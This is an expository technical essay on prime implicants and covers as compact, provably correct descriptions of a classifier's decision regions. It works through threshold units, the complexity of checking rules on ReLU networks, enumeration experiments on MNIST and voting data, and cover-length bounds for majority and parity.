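# Compact, checkable descriptions of the input regions where a learned classifier acts a given way

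## What a cover is and what checking it involves

A classifier is a function that takes an input, given as values for a fixed set of features, and returns one answer from a finite list. For example, a spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a digit recogniser returns one of ten digits. A training procedure produces a learned classifier by adjusting numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, until the classifier's answers fit a set of examples. The classifier can be accurate on new inputs even when a reader can learn almost nothing from those numbers.

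A classifier sorts its possible inputs by the answer it gives them, however it works inside. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, describe this as a partition of the inputs, with one part for each answer. Each part is a decision region, the set of all inputs that get a particular answer. Testing samples a region one input at a time, and thirty yes/no features already allow more than a billion inputs. A description made of conditions, such as "whenever these two features are on, the answer is yes", covers many inputs at once, and if each statement is proved, readers don't have to take it on trust. Researchers have long asked whether the decision regions of electrical circuits have descriptions that are short enough to read and provably correct, and have fairly recently begun asking the same about neural networks.

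### Vocabulary from circuit design

When each feature is 0 or 1, a literal is a feature or its negation, such as "a" or "not a". A term joins literals with "and", uses no feature twice, and leaves every feature it does not mention free. A term is an implicant if it guarantees the answer whatever values the free features take. A prime implicant is an implicant that loses this guarantee if any one of its literals is dropped. Terms joined by "or" make a formula in disjunctive normal form. If the terms are all implicants and together include every input in the decision region, they form a cover. If they include only some of those inputs, they form a partial cover.

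*The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (Quine, 1952) introduced prime implicants to help simplify logical formulas. This had a practical use because Claude Shannon had matched formulas with electric circuits in 1938, so a method for shortening formulas could also simplify circuits. Harvard's Computation Laboratory had already compiled a table of the simplest form of every formula with four or fewer letters. Quine remarked that one could in principle find the simplest form by trying every simpler formula in turn, but the difficulty was to find a procedure short enough to use. His first theorem narrows the search by showing that any simplest formula in disjunctive normal form consists only of prime implicants, since a term that is not prime contains a condition that can be dropped without changing what the formula expresses.

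The same objects were first used in circuits. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) also lists later uses in fault diagnosis, the analysis of configurable software and the explanation of machine-learning decisions.

### A worked example

For example, a single unit of a neural network might have three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when 3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible combinations of inputs.

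| a | b | c | 3a + 2b − 4c | Answer | Prime implicants that include the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | b and not c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | a and not c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | all three |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a and b |

We can derive the last column by first checking terms with one condition. The term "a" is not an implicant, because the input (1, 0, 1) satisfies it but gets a sum of −1. Similarly, "b" fails at (0, 1, 1) and "not c" fails at (0, 0, 0). The three opposite literals also fail, so every implicant has at least two conditions.

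There are twelve terms with exactly two conditions, and each leaves one feature free. For a single unit, a term passes if the sum still reaches 1 when the free feature takes its worst value. "a and b" leaves c free, and the worst case, c = 1, gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is just enough. "a and not c" has its worst case at b = 0, with a sum of 3, and "b and not c" has its worst case at a = 0, with a sum of 2. The other nine terms fail. The three that pass are prime, since no single condition is enough. A term with three conditions describes one input, and each of the four inputs in the region already satisfies one of the three shorter terms, so no three-condition term is prime.

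Quine's own routine produces the same list by working in the opposite direction. It starts from the four inputs in the region, written as full terms, and merges any two that differ in one feature. The input (1, 1, 0) merges with (1, 1, 1) into "a and b", with (1, 0, 0) into "a and not c", and with (0, 1, 0) into "b and not c". No two of these new terms can be merged, and any term left unmerged is prime.

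The cover needs all three terms. Only "a and b" includes (1, 1, 1), only "a and not c" includes (1, 0, 0), and only "b and not c" includes (0, 1, 0). Quine called such indispensable terms the core. Together, they mean that the function outputs 1 when at least two of "a", "b" and "not c" hold. The three conditions count equally in the function, though someone looking at the weights 3, 2 and −4 would probably have guessed that c counts for more than b.

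A cover may not be the shortest even if nothing can be removed from it. Quine gives the example of a function of three features that is true when the three are not all equal. It has six prime implicants, one for each way in which two features can differ. One of its covers has four terms, and removing any term, or any condition from a term, makes the cover wrong. Yet two other covers have only three terms each. Finding the shortest cover therefore requires a search over combinations of prime implicants. Three years later, in *A Way to Simplify Truth Functions*, Quine (1955) published a quicker way to list the prime implicants without first writing out every input. In a late footnote, he credited the central result to an Air Force report by Edward Samson and Burton Mills.

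### One input, or the whole region

Prime implicants have two distinct uses. One is to explain a single decision. A sufficient reason for the decision on an input is a prime implicant that the input satisfies. Liu and Lorini give the example of Alice, a loan applicant who is employed, is not male and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts people who are employed and are either male or property owners, so it rejects her. "Not male and not an owner" is a sufficient reason because, given those two facts, it would reject her whether or not she had a job and wherever she lived.

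The other purpose is to describe the region as a whole, which requires a cover. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the example of a college that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average, or work experience. The region "admit" has three prime implicants, each pairing the exam with one of the other conditions. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. Two of the prime implicants therefore apply to him, and these are the sufficient reasons for his admission. The third, which pairs the exam with a high grade average, is equally true of the classifier but does not apply to Greg.

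Sufficient reasons collected one input at a time form a cover only if the inputs behind them happen to reach every part of the region. Conversely, a cover may leave out reasons that matter to an individual, as Darwiche and Hirth warn. This happens with the "not all equal" function, where every input in the region has two sufficient reasons but each of the three-term covers lists only one of them.

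The word "global" also has another meaning in this literature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses "global sufficient reason" for a set of features whose values determine the classifier's answer on every input. Such a set identifies the relevant features but not which values lead to which answer. In the three-input example, the only such set is {a, b, c}, which tells the reader very little.

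### Bounds from inside and outside

When a full cover is too long, part of one may still be useful. A partial cover is an inner bound because it lies inside the decision region, so any input that satisfies one of its terms gets the region's answer. The complement, which is the set of inputs that get any other answer, also has prime implicants. A partial cover of the complement gives an outer bound, because the inputs it leaves out include the whole decision region.

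In the example, the complement has the prime implicants "not a and not b", "not a and c", and "not b and c". Suppose a method has found only "a and b" and "a and not c" for the region, and only "not a and not b" and "not a and c" for the complement. The inner bound then holds three inputs, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The outer bound holds those three plus (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The description leaves these last two undecided, although (0, 1, 0) is in the region and (1, 0, 1) is not. The gap between the bounds shows exactly how much an unfinished description leaves unknown, which an approximate description does not show.

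Engineers who verify neural networks use the same pair of bounds under other names. A network's pre-image for a given output is the set of inputs that lead to that output. Computing pre-images explicitly is intractable, so Murray and co-authors at Caltech and UC San Diego compute compact descriptions that provably over-approximate and under-approximate them.

### Soundness, coverage, length and cost

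Four measures allow a comparison between descriptions of very different models.

Soundness means that every term on the list guarantees the answer. The guarantee can cover all inputs or only those that can occur. Some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as Liu and Lorini's example of a pregnant male. A term that must hold even on impossible inputs may need extra conditions that serve no purpose in practice. Liem and Dubslaff compute prime implicants under constraints that exclude such inputs. They point out that earlier tools listed all prime implicants first and filtered them afterwards, which limited those tools to small cases.

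Coverage is the share of inputs that the description accounts for. It can be measured over all possible inputs or over real data, and a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which was used. A term with k yes/no conditions on n features leaves n − k features free, so it includes 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible inputs, a fraction of 2^(−k). In the example, each term has two conditions and includes a quarter of the inputs. The three terms' shares add up to three quarters, more than the half that the region occupies, because all three terms include (1, 1, 0). Ten conditions leave about one input in a thousand and twenty leave about one in a million, so a list whose terms all have at least twenty conditions needs more than half a million terms to account for half the input space. Real inputs occupy a small part of that space, so a term that includes a millionth of all possible inputs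 might include a third of the real ones, or none.

A cover's length is the number of terms it has and the number of conditions in each. Quine left open which to count first, and for most purposes the order hardly matters.

The last measure is the amount of computation needed to verify that the list is sound. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, names nearly the same ideals for a set of rules: correct, covering, small, and efficient to obtain. The fourth differs in that it concerns finding the rules, which can take far more or far less computation than checking them. A reader who receives a finished list cares mainly about checking it.

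Improving a cover on one measure can make it worse on another. A cover that lists every input in the region as its own term is perfectly sound, has full coverage, and takes only one run of the classifier per term to check, but it is far too long. Shorter terms each cover more inputs, but checking each one requires a stronger proof.

In an early experiment, reported in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a small network to model a robot arm with five joints and looked for rules separating safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit its table. The features are angles, so coverage is measured by volume instead of by counting inputs. One rule needed only two conditions, an upper limit of 90.5° on the second joint and of 27.3° on the third, and it covered 17.1% of the space. In his table of average results, cumulative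 coverage is 30.2% after 10 rules, 47.8% after 100, 61.6% after 1,000 and 84.4% after 10,000. (The text of the paper also says that about 11 rules cover more than half the space, which is hard to reconcile with the table.) The later rules are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where only small regions fit, and Thrun expected that no finite number of rules would cover the whole space.

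### Decision diagrams and ReLU networks

How long checking takes depends heavily on how the classifier is represented. A decision diagram is a graph of yes/no tests with shared branches. To classify an input, we start at the top, test the feature named there, and follow the matching branch, repeating this until a branch ends in an answer. For the three-input unit, we test a first and then b. If both are 1 the answer is 1, and if both are 0 the answer is 0. If they differ, one shared test of c decides. The diagram has four tests because b is tested on each side of a. To check a term, we follow only the branches it permits, taking both wherever a feature is free, and see whether the wrong answer is reachable. de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, note that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even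 for a somewhat more general family of circuits. However, the size of the diagram depends on the order of the tests, and for some functions it grows exponentially with the number of features.

A ReLU network usually comes without such a diagram. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs x and y, for instance, a unit might output 2x − y − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Every unit is therefore either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear conditions are easy to solve. But m units can have up to 2^m combinations of on and off. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) writes each unit as a few linear constraints with one yes/no variable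 for its state. To check a term, a general-purpose solver then searches for an input that satisfies the term and gets a different answer. If there is none, the term is an implicant. A program that does this kind of work is called a verifier.

### Three checks on a list of rules

Wurm treats a rule as a statement of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Wurm asks whether a list of such rules is true of a given network, whether it is consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey all the rules, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that the rules permit at most one output for each input.

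He proves that the first problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is essentially a counterexample, an input on which the rule fails, so every wrong rule has a short refutation. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them, including proving that a logical formula can never be true. No known method for co-NP-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Proving that a rule is correct may therefore require ruling out an enormous number of cases.

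Wurm proves that refutations are short by recording which units are on and which are off at the failing input. Given that record, confirming the failure only requires solving a system of linear conditions. He proves hardness by taking an arbitrary logical formula and building a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 somewhere in the unit cube exactly when the formula can be true. The rule "everywhere in the cube, the output stays below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula cannot be true. The condition of that rule is a single box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, so checking is hard even for rules this simple.

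He obtains the same result for Boolean networks, whose units output 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, although in his proof the difficulty comes from the rule's condition, which may be any formula. Restricting conditions to terms, which are much simpler, does not remove the difficulty, because a Boolean network can compute any Boolean circuit, and checking whether the empty term guarantees the answer 1 means checking whether the circuit always outputs 1.

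Wurm shows that checking consistency and checking exhaustiveness are both co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, but he does not show that either belongs to co-NP. His hardness proof for consistency relies on rules with elaborate conditions, and consistency is easier to check for some simpler rules. Monotonicity rules ("raising this feature never lowers that output") are always consistent, because a constant function obeys all of them. For lists of terms over yes/no features, a program can quickly compare all pairs. Two terms that lead to different answers conflict unless some feature must be 1 in one and 0 in the other. Once the first check has succeeded, consistency needs no separate check, because the network itself obeys every rule.

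Checking exhaustiveness is hard even for terms. Given one list of terms for the region and another for its complement, we must check that every input satisfies at least one term. This is equivalent to checking that the negation of the disjunction of all the terms is unsatisfiable, which is the standard co-NP-complete problem for CNF formulas. The difficulty is independent of the network. Even when every rule has been proven, finding out whether the rules leave a gap can still be a hard computation.

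Wurm also proves that if a finite list of rules about conditions on inputs and outputs is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, that network computes a constant function. Any other network has a small patch where its output changes steadily, and one can shift the values slightly inside the patch without breaking any rule, so the rules don't determine the function. This theorem is about numerical outputs, so it doesn't rule out exact finite descriptions of decision regions. Such a description only has to settle which answer the network gives, and finitely many linear conditions can do that because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces. There may still be too many conditions for anyone to read.

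Thrun verified extracted rules in 1994, although Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted this before his own paper. Thrun's method attaches an interval of possible values to every unit, assumes that the rule's conclusion is false, and shrinks the intervals by linear programming. If some interval becomes empty, the rule holds. The method examines layers one at a time and can fail to confirm correct rules, but any rule it confirms is proven. By 2019 another group had also proved rules on a ReLU network for aircraft collision avoidance. Wurm seems to have added the classification of how hard the checks are.

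A worst-case result like his doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to check. Solvers settle many large instances of co-NP-complete problems quickly, and we can only learn by experiment how far this holds for trained networks.

### Finding implicants

Finding implicants is harder than checking them in some respects and nearly as easy in others. De Colnet and Marquis observe that producing even one prime implicant from a formula alone is NP-hard, because a formula has a prime implicant exactly when some assignment makes it true.

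An example input removes that obstacle. Ignatiev and colleagues start from the full list of the input's feature values, which trivially guarantees the answer, and try to drop the conditions one at a time. Each time, a solver checks whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the answer, and if they don't, the dropped condition is restored. One pass through the features is enough, because a condition that cannot be dropped from a longer term cannot be dropped from a shorter version of it either. On the input (1, 1, 0) of the worked example, "a" can be dropped, but then "b" and "not c" must both stay, which leaves "b and not c". Trying "not c" first would have left "a and b". The order therefore determines which sufficient reason the procedure finds, and the procedure does not favour short ones.

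Finding the shortest implicant is harder by one complexity level. Liem and Dubslaff cite a result that deciding whether an implicant shorter than a given one exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class have the form "is there a choice such that, for all cases, something holds?", and even a perfect solver for ordinary search problems would not make them easy. According to Bassan and colleagues, earlier work found that computing the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks and NP-hard even for decision trees.

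Bassan and colleagues report that a guarantee that holds with, say, 95% probability over the free features can be harder to compute than an exact one. The three-input unit shows why. With no features fixed, half of all inputs get the answer 1. The input (1, 0, 0) also gets 1, but fixing its value b = 0 lowers the share to a quarter. Because fixing another feature can lower the probability, the one-pass method no longer works. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, where a minimal exact one is easy to compute.

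A function can also have a very large number of prime implicants. With n features there are 3^n terms, since each feature can be required on, required off or left free, and some functions have on the order of 3^n/n prime implicants, occasionally more than there are inputs in the region. De Colnet and Marquis show how to generate any desired number k of them from a decision diagram in time polynomial in k and the size of the diagram. Surprisingly, the local version of the task, listing all sufficient reasons for one input, seems harder. A method that did this in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and the length of the list would settle a question about hypergraphs that has been open for decades.

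A cover rarely needs every prime implicant, but even the shortest cover can be very long. The parity function, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of its n features are on. Flipping any feature flips the output, so an implicant has to fix all of them, and the only cover lists all 2^(n−1) inputs in the region individually. A decision diagram for the same function has only about two tests per feature. Parity is an extreme case, but covers can also be long for a function as simple as a single threshold unit.

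## One threshold unit: a complete cover and its length

The three-input example 3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 1 was a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its yes/no inputs reaches a threshold. Checking a term on such a unit takes a single addition, so these units show how long covers become when checking takes little computation. In *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron*, Borowski and Choi (2023) wrote a program that lists a unit's prime implicants, starting with the shortest. They ran it to completion on one unit that distinguishes handwritten digits and another that predicts the party of members of Congress.

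### Finding the shortest term

Their main example is the unit −4a − 2b + 3c + 5d ≥ 3. Its sum is lowest, at −6, when a and b are 1 and the others 0, and highest, at 8, when c and d are 1 and the others 0. The unit's range is therefore −6 to 8. A unit always passes if its lowest possible sum reaches the threshold, and always fails if its highest possible sum falls short of it. (The paper's first proposition says that a unit also always fails when the highest sum equals the threshold. That is a slip, which the later text avoids. Setting d = 0 leaves −4a − 2b + 3c ≥ 3, whose highest sum is exactly 3, and this unit still passes when c is the only feature on.)

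The gap is the distance from the lowest sum to the threshold, here 3 − (−6) = 9. Fixing a feature at its helpful value, which is 1 for a positive weight and 0 for a negative one, closes the gap by the size of the weight. So d = 1 closes 5, a = 0 closes 4, c = 1 closes 3 and b = 0 closes 2. Unhelpful conditions close nothing. A term is an implicant exactly when its helpful conditions close the whole gap, so the shortest implicant uses the fewest of the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2 that add up to at least 9. Taking the largest numbers first gives 5 + 4, which is the term "d and not a".

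This greedy choice always gives a shortest selection. If a shortest selection leaves out the largest number, we can swap that number in for any number in the selection without lowering the total. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear classifiers in general. The task resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but it is easy because every condition adds the same amount to the length. Sorting the weights takes most of the running time. By contrast, the same task is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks in general.

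Marques-Silva and colleagues explain one input at a time. For each feature, they calculate how far the score would fall if the feature moved from its present value to its worst one. In their example, a naive Bayes classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from whether they like each of four radio stations. The classifier multiplies one probability per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. It classifies a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4 as young. The possible falls for stations 1 to 4 are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and a sufficient reason needs a total above 12.26. The first two add up to 12.33, so liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are just enough. The method also handles real-valued features with known limits, using conditions of the form "at least this value" or "at most this value".

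### Listing the rest

To find the remaining terms, Borowski and Choi build a tree of smaller units. The program takes the feature with the largest weight, here d, and creates one branch for each of its values. Setting d = 1 leaves −4a − 2b + 3c ≥ −2, with a gap of 4, while setting d = 0 leaves −4a − 2b + 3c ≥ 3, with the gap still 9. A branch ends once its unit always passes or always fails. The program keeps the open branches in a queue and uses best-first search, always extending the most promising one. It ranks branches by the smallest number of features each must fix before it passes, which it finds with the greedy method.

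In the example, the branch d = 1 needs only one more feature, for a total of two, and the branch d = 0 needs all three others, for a total of four. The program therefore extends d = 1 by fixing a. With a = 0 the unit always passes, which yields "d and not a". With a = 1 it becomes −2b + 3c ≥ 2, and this needs both c and b, again for a total of four. The two open branches then lead to the last two passing paths:

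- d = 1, a = 1, c = 1, b = 0
- d = 0, a = 0, c = 1, b = 0

Each of these contains an unhelpful setting, a = 1 in one and d = 0 in the other. Dropping these settings leaves "d and c and not b" and "not a and c and not b". What remains is always prime, because the last feature on a passing path has the smallest weight and the gap was still open without it. Removing a helpful condition with a larger weight would therefore also reopen the gap.

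No input follows two of the full paths, so they can be used to count inputs. Four inputs follow the two-step path and one follows each four-step path, so 6 of the 16 inputs are in the region. A second search, for branches that always fail, gives five prime implicants of the complement, each with two conditions, and the other ten inputs follow its paths. Since 6 + 10 = 16, the two lists together cover every input. Wurm proved that checking two arbitrary lists for gaps is hard, but when no input follows two paths, we can check by adding the counts.

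The complete list of a threshold unit's prime implicants is also its shortest cover, because each one covers an input that no other covers. For "d and not a", one such input gives the other features their unhelpful values, b = 1 and c = 0. Every other prime implicant needs a helpful condition that this input lacks, and the same argument works for each term. Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013), in *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, call this list the canonical formula when the function is monotone, meaning that switching a feature on never turns the answer from 1 to 0. Every threshold unit becomes monotone if we replace each feature with a negative weight by its negation. The lengths that Borowski and Choi report are therefore the smallest possible for their units.

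Their program builds on a result by Marques-Silva and colleagues about the wait between successive terms. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, can skip any branch whose remaining weights are too small to close the gap. Every branch it enters then leads to a new sufficient reason, so the wait grows only in proportion to the number of features. The search lists the reasons for a single input, but it can also produce the whole cover, because the input with every feature at its helpful value satisfies all the region's prime implicants.

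Marques-Silva and colleagues timed their program on classifiers for 37 datasets, with 94,174 inputs to explain. It never took more than 12 seconds to list a million sufficient reasons for an input. An earlier tool has to compile each classifier into a decision diagram first, and it managed this for only 9 of the 37 within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The inputs had 29,207 sufficient reasons each on average, with the count capped at a million per input, and few people would read that many for one decision.

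### Two trained units

The digit experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to 784 black or white pixels. Borowski and Choi trained a unit for each of the 45 pairs of digits. The voting experiment uses 16 key votes by the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. The table shows how many implicants each search needed to reach the 95% mark, where the inner and outer bounds leave 5% of all possible inputs undecided.

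| | 0 against 1 | Party from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no features | 784 | 16 |
| 95% mark, best-first search | 65,176 | 406 |
| 95% mark, depth-first, largest weight first | 176,219 | 893 |
| 95% mark, depth-first, features in their given order | 873,228 | 3,384 |
| Full cover of the region | 220,640 | 1,243 |
| Full cover of the complement | 229,964 | 1,193 |

The order of the search greatly affects how many implicants are needed. Over all 45 pairs of digits, depth-first search with the largest weight first needed on average 2.74 times as many implicants as best-first search, and taking the pixels in their given order needed 51 times as many. However, best-first search can run out of memory because its queue of open branches can grow exponentially.

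Even so, 65,176 terms is far too many for a person to read. (The paper is unclear about whether this figure counts the terms for both answers together. If it does, it is 14% of the two full covers combined.) The cover is sound and complete, and a machine can check it in moments, but the short terms at the top of the list are more useful to people.

One threshold unit separates images of 4 from images of 8. Its sufficient reason for classifying one image as a 4 consists of six pixels, with three white (inked) ones at the left and right and three black ones near the top. Once those six pixels have these values, the other 778 make no difference. For an image of an 8, three pixels suffice, two black ones at the sides and a white one near the top. Borowski and Choi infer that the unit detects the horizontal stroke of a 4 at the sides and the closed loop of an 8 at the top. This simple test gave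 it 92.88% accuracy on its training images, and they show a 4 and an 8 that it misclassifies because they don't fit the pattern. The pixels are proven to suffice, while the strokes and loops are a human interpretation, though the two misclassified images support it.

The voting unit has even shorter reasons. Three votes can be enough for the answer "Democrat" and five for "Republican". The paper lists six of these short reasons, and all of them include the votes on a budget resolution and a freeze of physicians' fees. The complete covers are much longer, with 2,436 terms in total.

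### Coverage of what?

The 95% figures count all possible inputs equally. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of this size, and almost all of them look like noise. The unit outputs 1 on 45% of all possible images, but these figures don't measure what share of actual digits the first 65,176 terms account for. Borowski and Choi don't report that share, although they could have found it by running the training images through the list.

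For the voting unit, the vote counts in the paper allow an estimate of how many Democrats or Republicans a reason applies to. One reason for "Democrat" has three conditions: a vote for the budget resolution, one against the fee freeze, and one against a tax deduction for education. It covers an eighth of all possible voting records. Of the 267 Democrats, 238 cast the first of these votes, 253 the second and 231 the third, counting missing votes as the paper does. At least 188 Democrats, or 70%, must therefore meet all three conditions. One reason for "Republican" has five conditions and covers only 3% of possible records, but by the same calculation it applies to at least 84 of the 168 Republicans.

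Two of the 2,436 terms therefore cover at least 272 of the 435 members. Party members vote alike, so real records occupy a small part of the space, and a few terms can cover most of them. Borowski and Choi filled in each missing vote with the majority position of the member's party, which makes the parties look slightly more uniform than they were, but this has little effect on these three- and five-vote terms. A few terms may also cover most real digit images, since a trained unit usually puts real examples far from its threshold. The next section, on the image network, describes the opposite problem, that a term with many free pixels holds mostly for images nobody would ever see.

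Training also helped shorten the digit units' covers. Borowski and Choi used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the weights and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. A pixel with zero weight never appears in a prime implicant. They set the penalty high, so the units probably ignore most of the 784 pixels, and their covers are much shorter than a unit with hundreds of comparable weights would need.

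### Why a one-line rule can need a long list

The majority function shows how long a threshold unit's cover can be. It outputs 1 when more than half of its n features are on. When n is odd, it is a threshold unit with every weight 1 and threshold k = (n + 1)/2. Any implicant that covers an input with exactly k features on must require all k of them, because if one were free, switching it off would leave only k − 1 on, which is below the threshold. Two different inputs of this kind cannot share an implicant, because it would have to require more than k features to be on, and each input has only k. The cover therefore needs a separate term for every way of choosing k features out of n.

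Parity needs even more terms, 2^(n−1), as we have seen. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit Lupanov with the proof that no function needs more. This holds because the inputs form 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in the first feature, and one term is enough to cover whichever inputs in a pair are in the region.

| Features (n) | Majority: terms in the cover | Majority: tests in a diagram | Parity: terms in the cover | Parity: tests in a diagram |
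|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 15 | 6,435 | 64 | 16,384 | 29 |
| 101 | about 2 × 10^29 | 2,601 | about 10^30 | 201 |

A decision diagram for the majority of 2k − 1 features stays small because it tests the features one after another and only has to track how many have been on and how many off. It stops as soon as either count reaches k, so at each test both counts are between 0 and k − 1, and the diagram has k² tests. For three features this gives four, the size of the diagram for 3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 1, which is a majority of "a", "b" and "not c". A single term cannot express "any 51 of these 101 features", so the cover needs a separate term for each group of 51.

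The same idea works for other units with whole-number weights, except that the diagram keeps a running total instead of a count. Borowski and Choi note that the diagram stays manageable as long as the sum of the weights is not too large. For arbitrary weights, compiling a unit into a diagram is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the unit outputs 1 more often than 0, even though we can find its shortest implicant almost at once.

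No single unit has more prime implicants than majority on the same number of features. One prime implicant's conditions can't all appear in another, and Sperner's theorem limits how many sets of features there can be when none contains another. Blais and colleagues point out that majority reaches this limit, which is about 3 × 10^234 terms for 784 features. The digit unit has 220,640 prime implicants, and a unit with 20 features has at most 184,756, so the digit unit must give non-zero weights to at least 21 pixels.

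### Allowing mistakes

A shorter list might still be useful if it were wrong on a small share of inputs. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, showed that allowing such errors makes the list for majority far shorter. For any fixed error share below one half, a list whose length grows like 2 to the power of a constant multiple of √n is enough, and only the size of that multiple can be reduced. According to *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020), for an error share of about ε, each term has w = √n/ε conditions and the list has about 0.7 × 2^w terms.

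One way to get such a list is to draw the terms at random, each requiring w features to be on. If exactly half of an input's features are on, each term holds with probability about 2^(−w), and at least one term holds with probability about one half. Turning on a few more features makes each condition slightly more likely to hold, and because a term has many conditions, its probability rises steeply. The list's output therefore switches from mostly 0 to mostly 1 close to the halfway point, as majority does. For 101 features and 10% errors, a rough calculation gives terms of about forty conditions and a list of about 4 × 10^11 terms, down from 2 × 10^29.

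But none of these terms is an implicant. Having 40 features on does not guarantee that 51 are on, so each term is wrong for some inputs, and the reader cannot tell which. A description meant to be proven would have to be a partial cover, whose only errors are the inputs it misses.

Blais and colleagues prove that allowing this kind of error shortens the list for majority far less. Even if the list misses a tenth of all inputs, it needs at least 2^(n − c√n·log n) terms for some constant c, so the exponent is close to n when n is large. The proof is a counting argument. A true term must require at least k features to be on, and dropping its other conditions only makes it include more inputs. The list must include most of the inputs with slightly more than k features on. If it missed many of them, it would miss at least as large a share of the inputs closer to the threshold, and the missed inputs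 would total more than a tenth of the space. But each term includes only a tiny fraction of the inputs with that many features on, so the list needs many terms. For 101 features, applying this argument to the inputs with 59 features on shows that the list needs more than 5 × 10^19 terms.

This makes the results on the trained units look better than they would on majority. The searches on those units could reach the 95% mark with a fraction of the full cover because some features weigh much more than others, so a few conditions on the heavily weighted features determine the output for a large share of inputs. This isn't possible on majority, where all features have equal weight.

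False terms can also shorten a list when they are wrong on very few inputs. Blais and colleagues give an example with two groups of features, where the answer is 1 when each group has at least one feature on. With 10 features in the first group and 50 in the second, the exact cover has 500 terms, one for each pair. A list of 59 terms is wrong on only 511 of the 2^60 inputs. Fifty of its terms pair the first feature of the small group with each feature of the large group. The other nine each require that first feature to be off and another feature of the small group to be on, and they are wrong only when the whole large group is off. These nine terms use "not", which never shortens an exact cover of a monotone function. Here, though, for large groups, any equally accurate list without "not" grows with the square of the group size.

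### The sensitivity argument

Allowing errors shortens the list less for parity than for majority, though more than one might expect. Blais and Tan show that a list for parity with error share ε needs only 2^((1−2ε)n) terms. For an error share of one quarter, their method splits the features into two halves and answers 1 if either half has an even number of features on. When the total is odd, exactly one half is even, so the answer is right. When the total is even, the halves are both even or both odd, and the answer is wrong only when both are even, which happens on a quarter of all inputs. Each half takes 2^(n/2 − 1) terms, so the whole list has 2^(n/2).

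To show that one cannot do much better, Blais and Tan use the sensitivity of a function, which is the number of features whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. Parity has sensitivity n. A list whose terms have at most w conditions has sensitivity at most w. The proof is simple when half of all inputs get the answer 1. Each of these inputs satisfies some term, and flipping a feature outside that term leaves the answer at 1, so at most w flips change the answer. Every flip that changes the answer connects an input with answer 1 to one with answer 0, so both halves have the same average. Amano proved that the bound holds whatever share of inputs gets the answer 1.

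A small share of errors can lower the sensitivity only a little. Changing the answer on one input affects at most n flips at that input and one flip at each of its n neighbours. If the list is wrong on a share ε of the inputs, its sensitivity can differ from parity's by at most 2εn, so some term must have at least (1 − 2ε)n conditions. With 10% errors, some term must still test at least 80% of the features.

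A function that needs long terms also needs a long list. A term with many conditions includes so few inputs that we could delete all the longest terms from a short list and hardly add to the error. The remaining terms would be too short for parity, so the list must have been long, with roughly 2^(0.8n) terms in this case. Gopalan, Meka and Reingold prove a partial converse for every function. If terms with w conditions are enough, a list with error share ε needs at most (w log(1/ε))^(O(w)) of them, however long the original list was. The number of conditions per term thus largely determines the length of an approximate list.

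This argument fails for majority. Flipping one feature changes the output only for inputs close to the halfway point, so majority's sensitivity is about 0.8√n, or 8 for 101 features. Errors on a tenth of the inputs could change the sensitivity by as much as 20, so the argument gives no lower limit. O'Donnell and Wimmer's matching limit for majority therefore needs a different proof.

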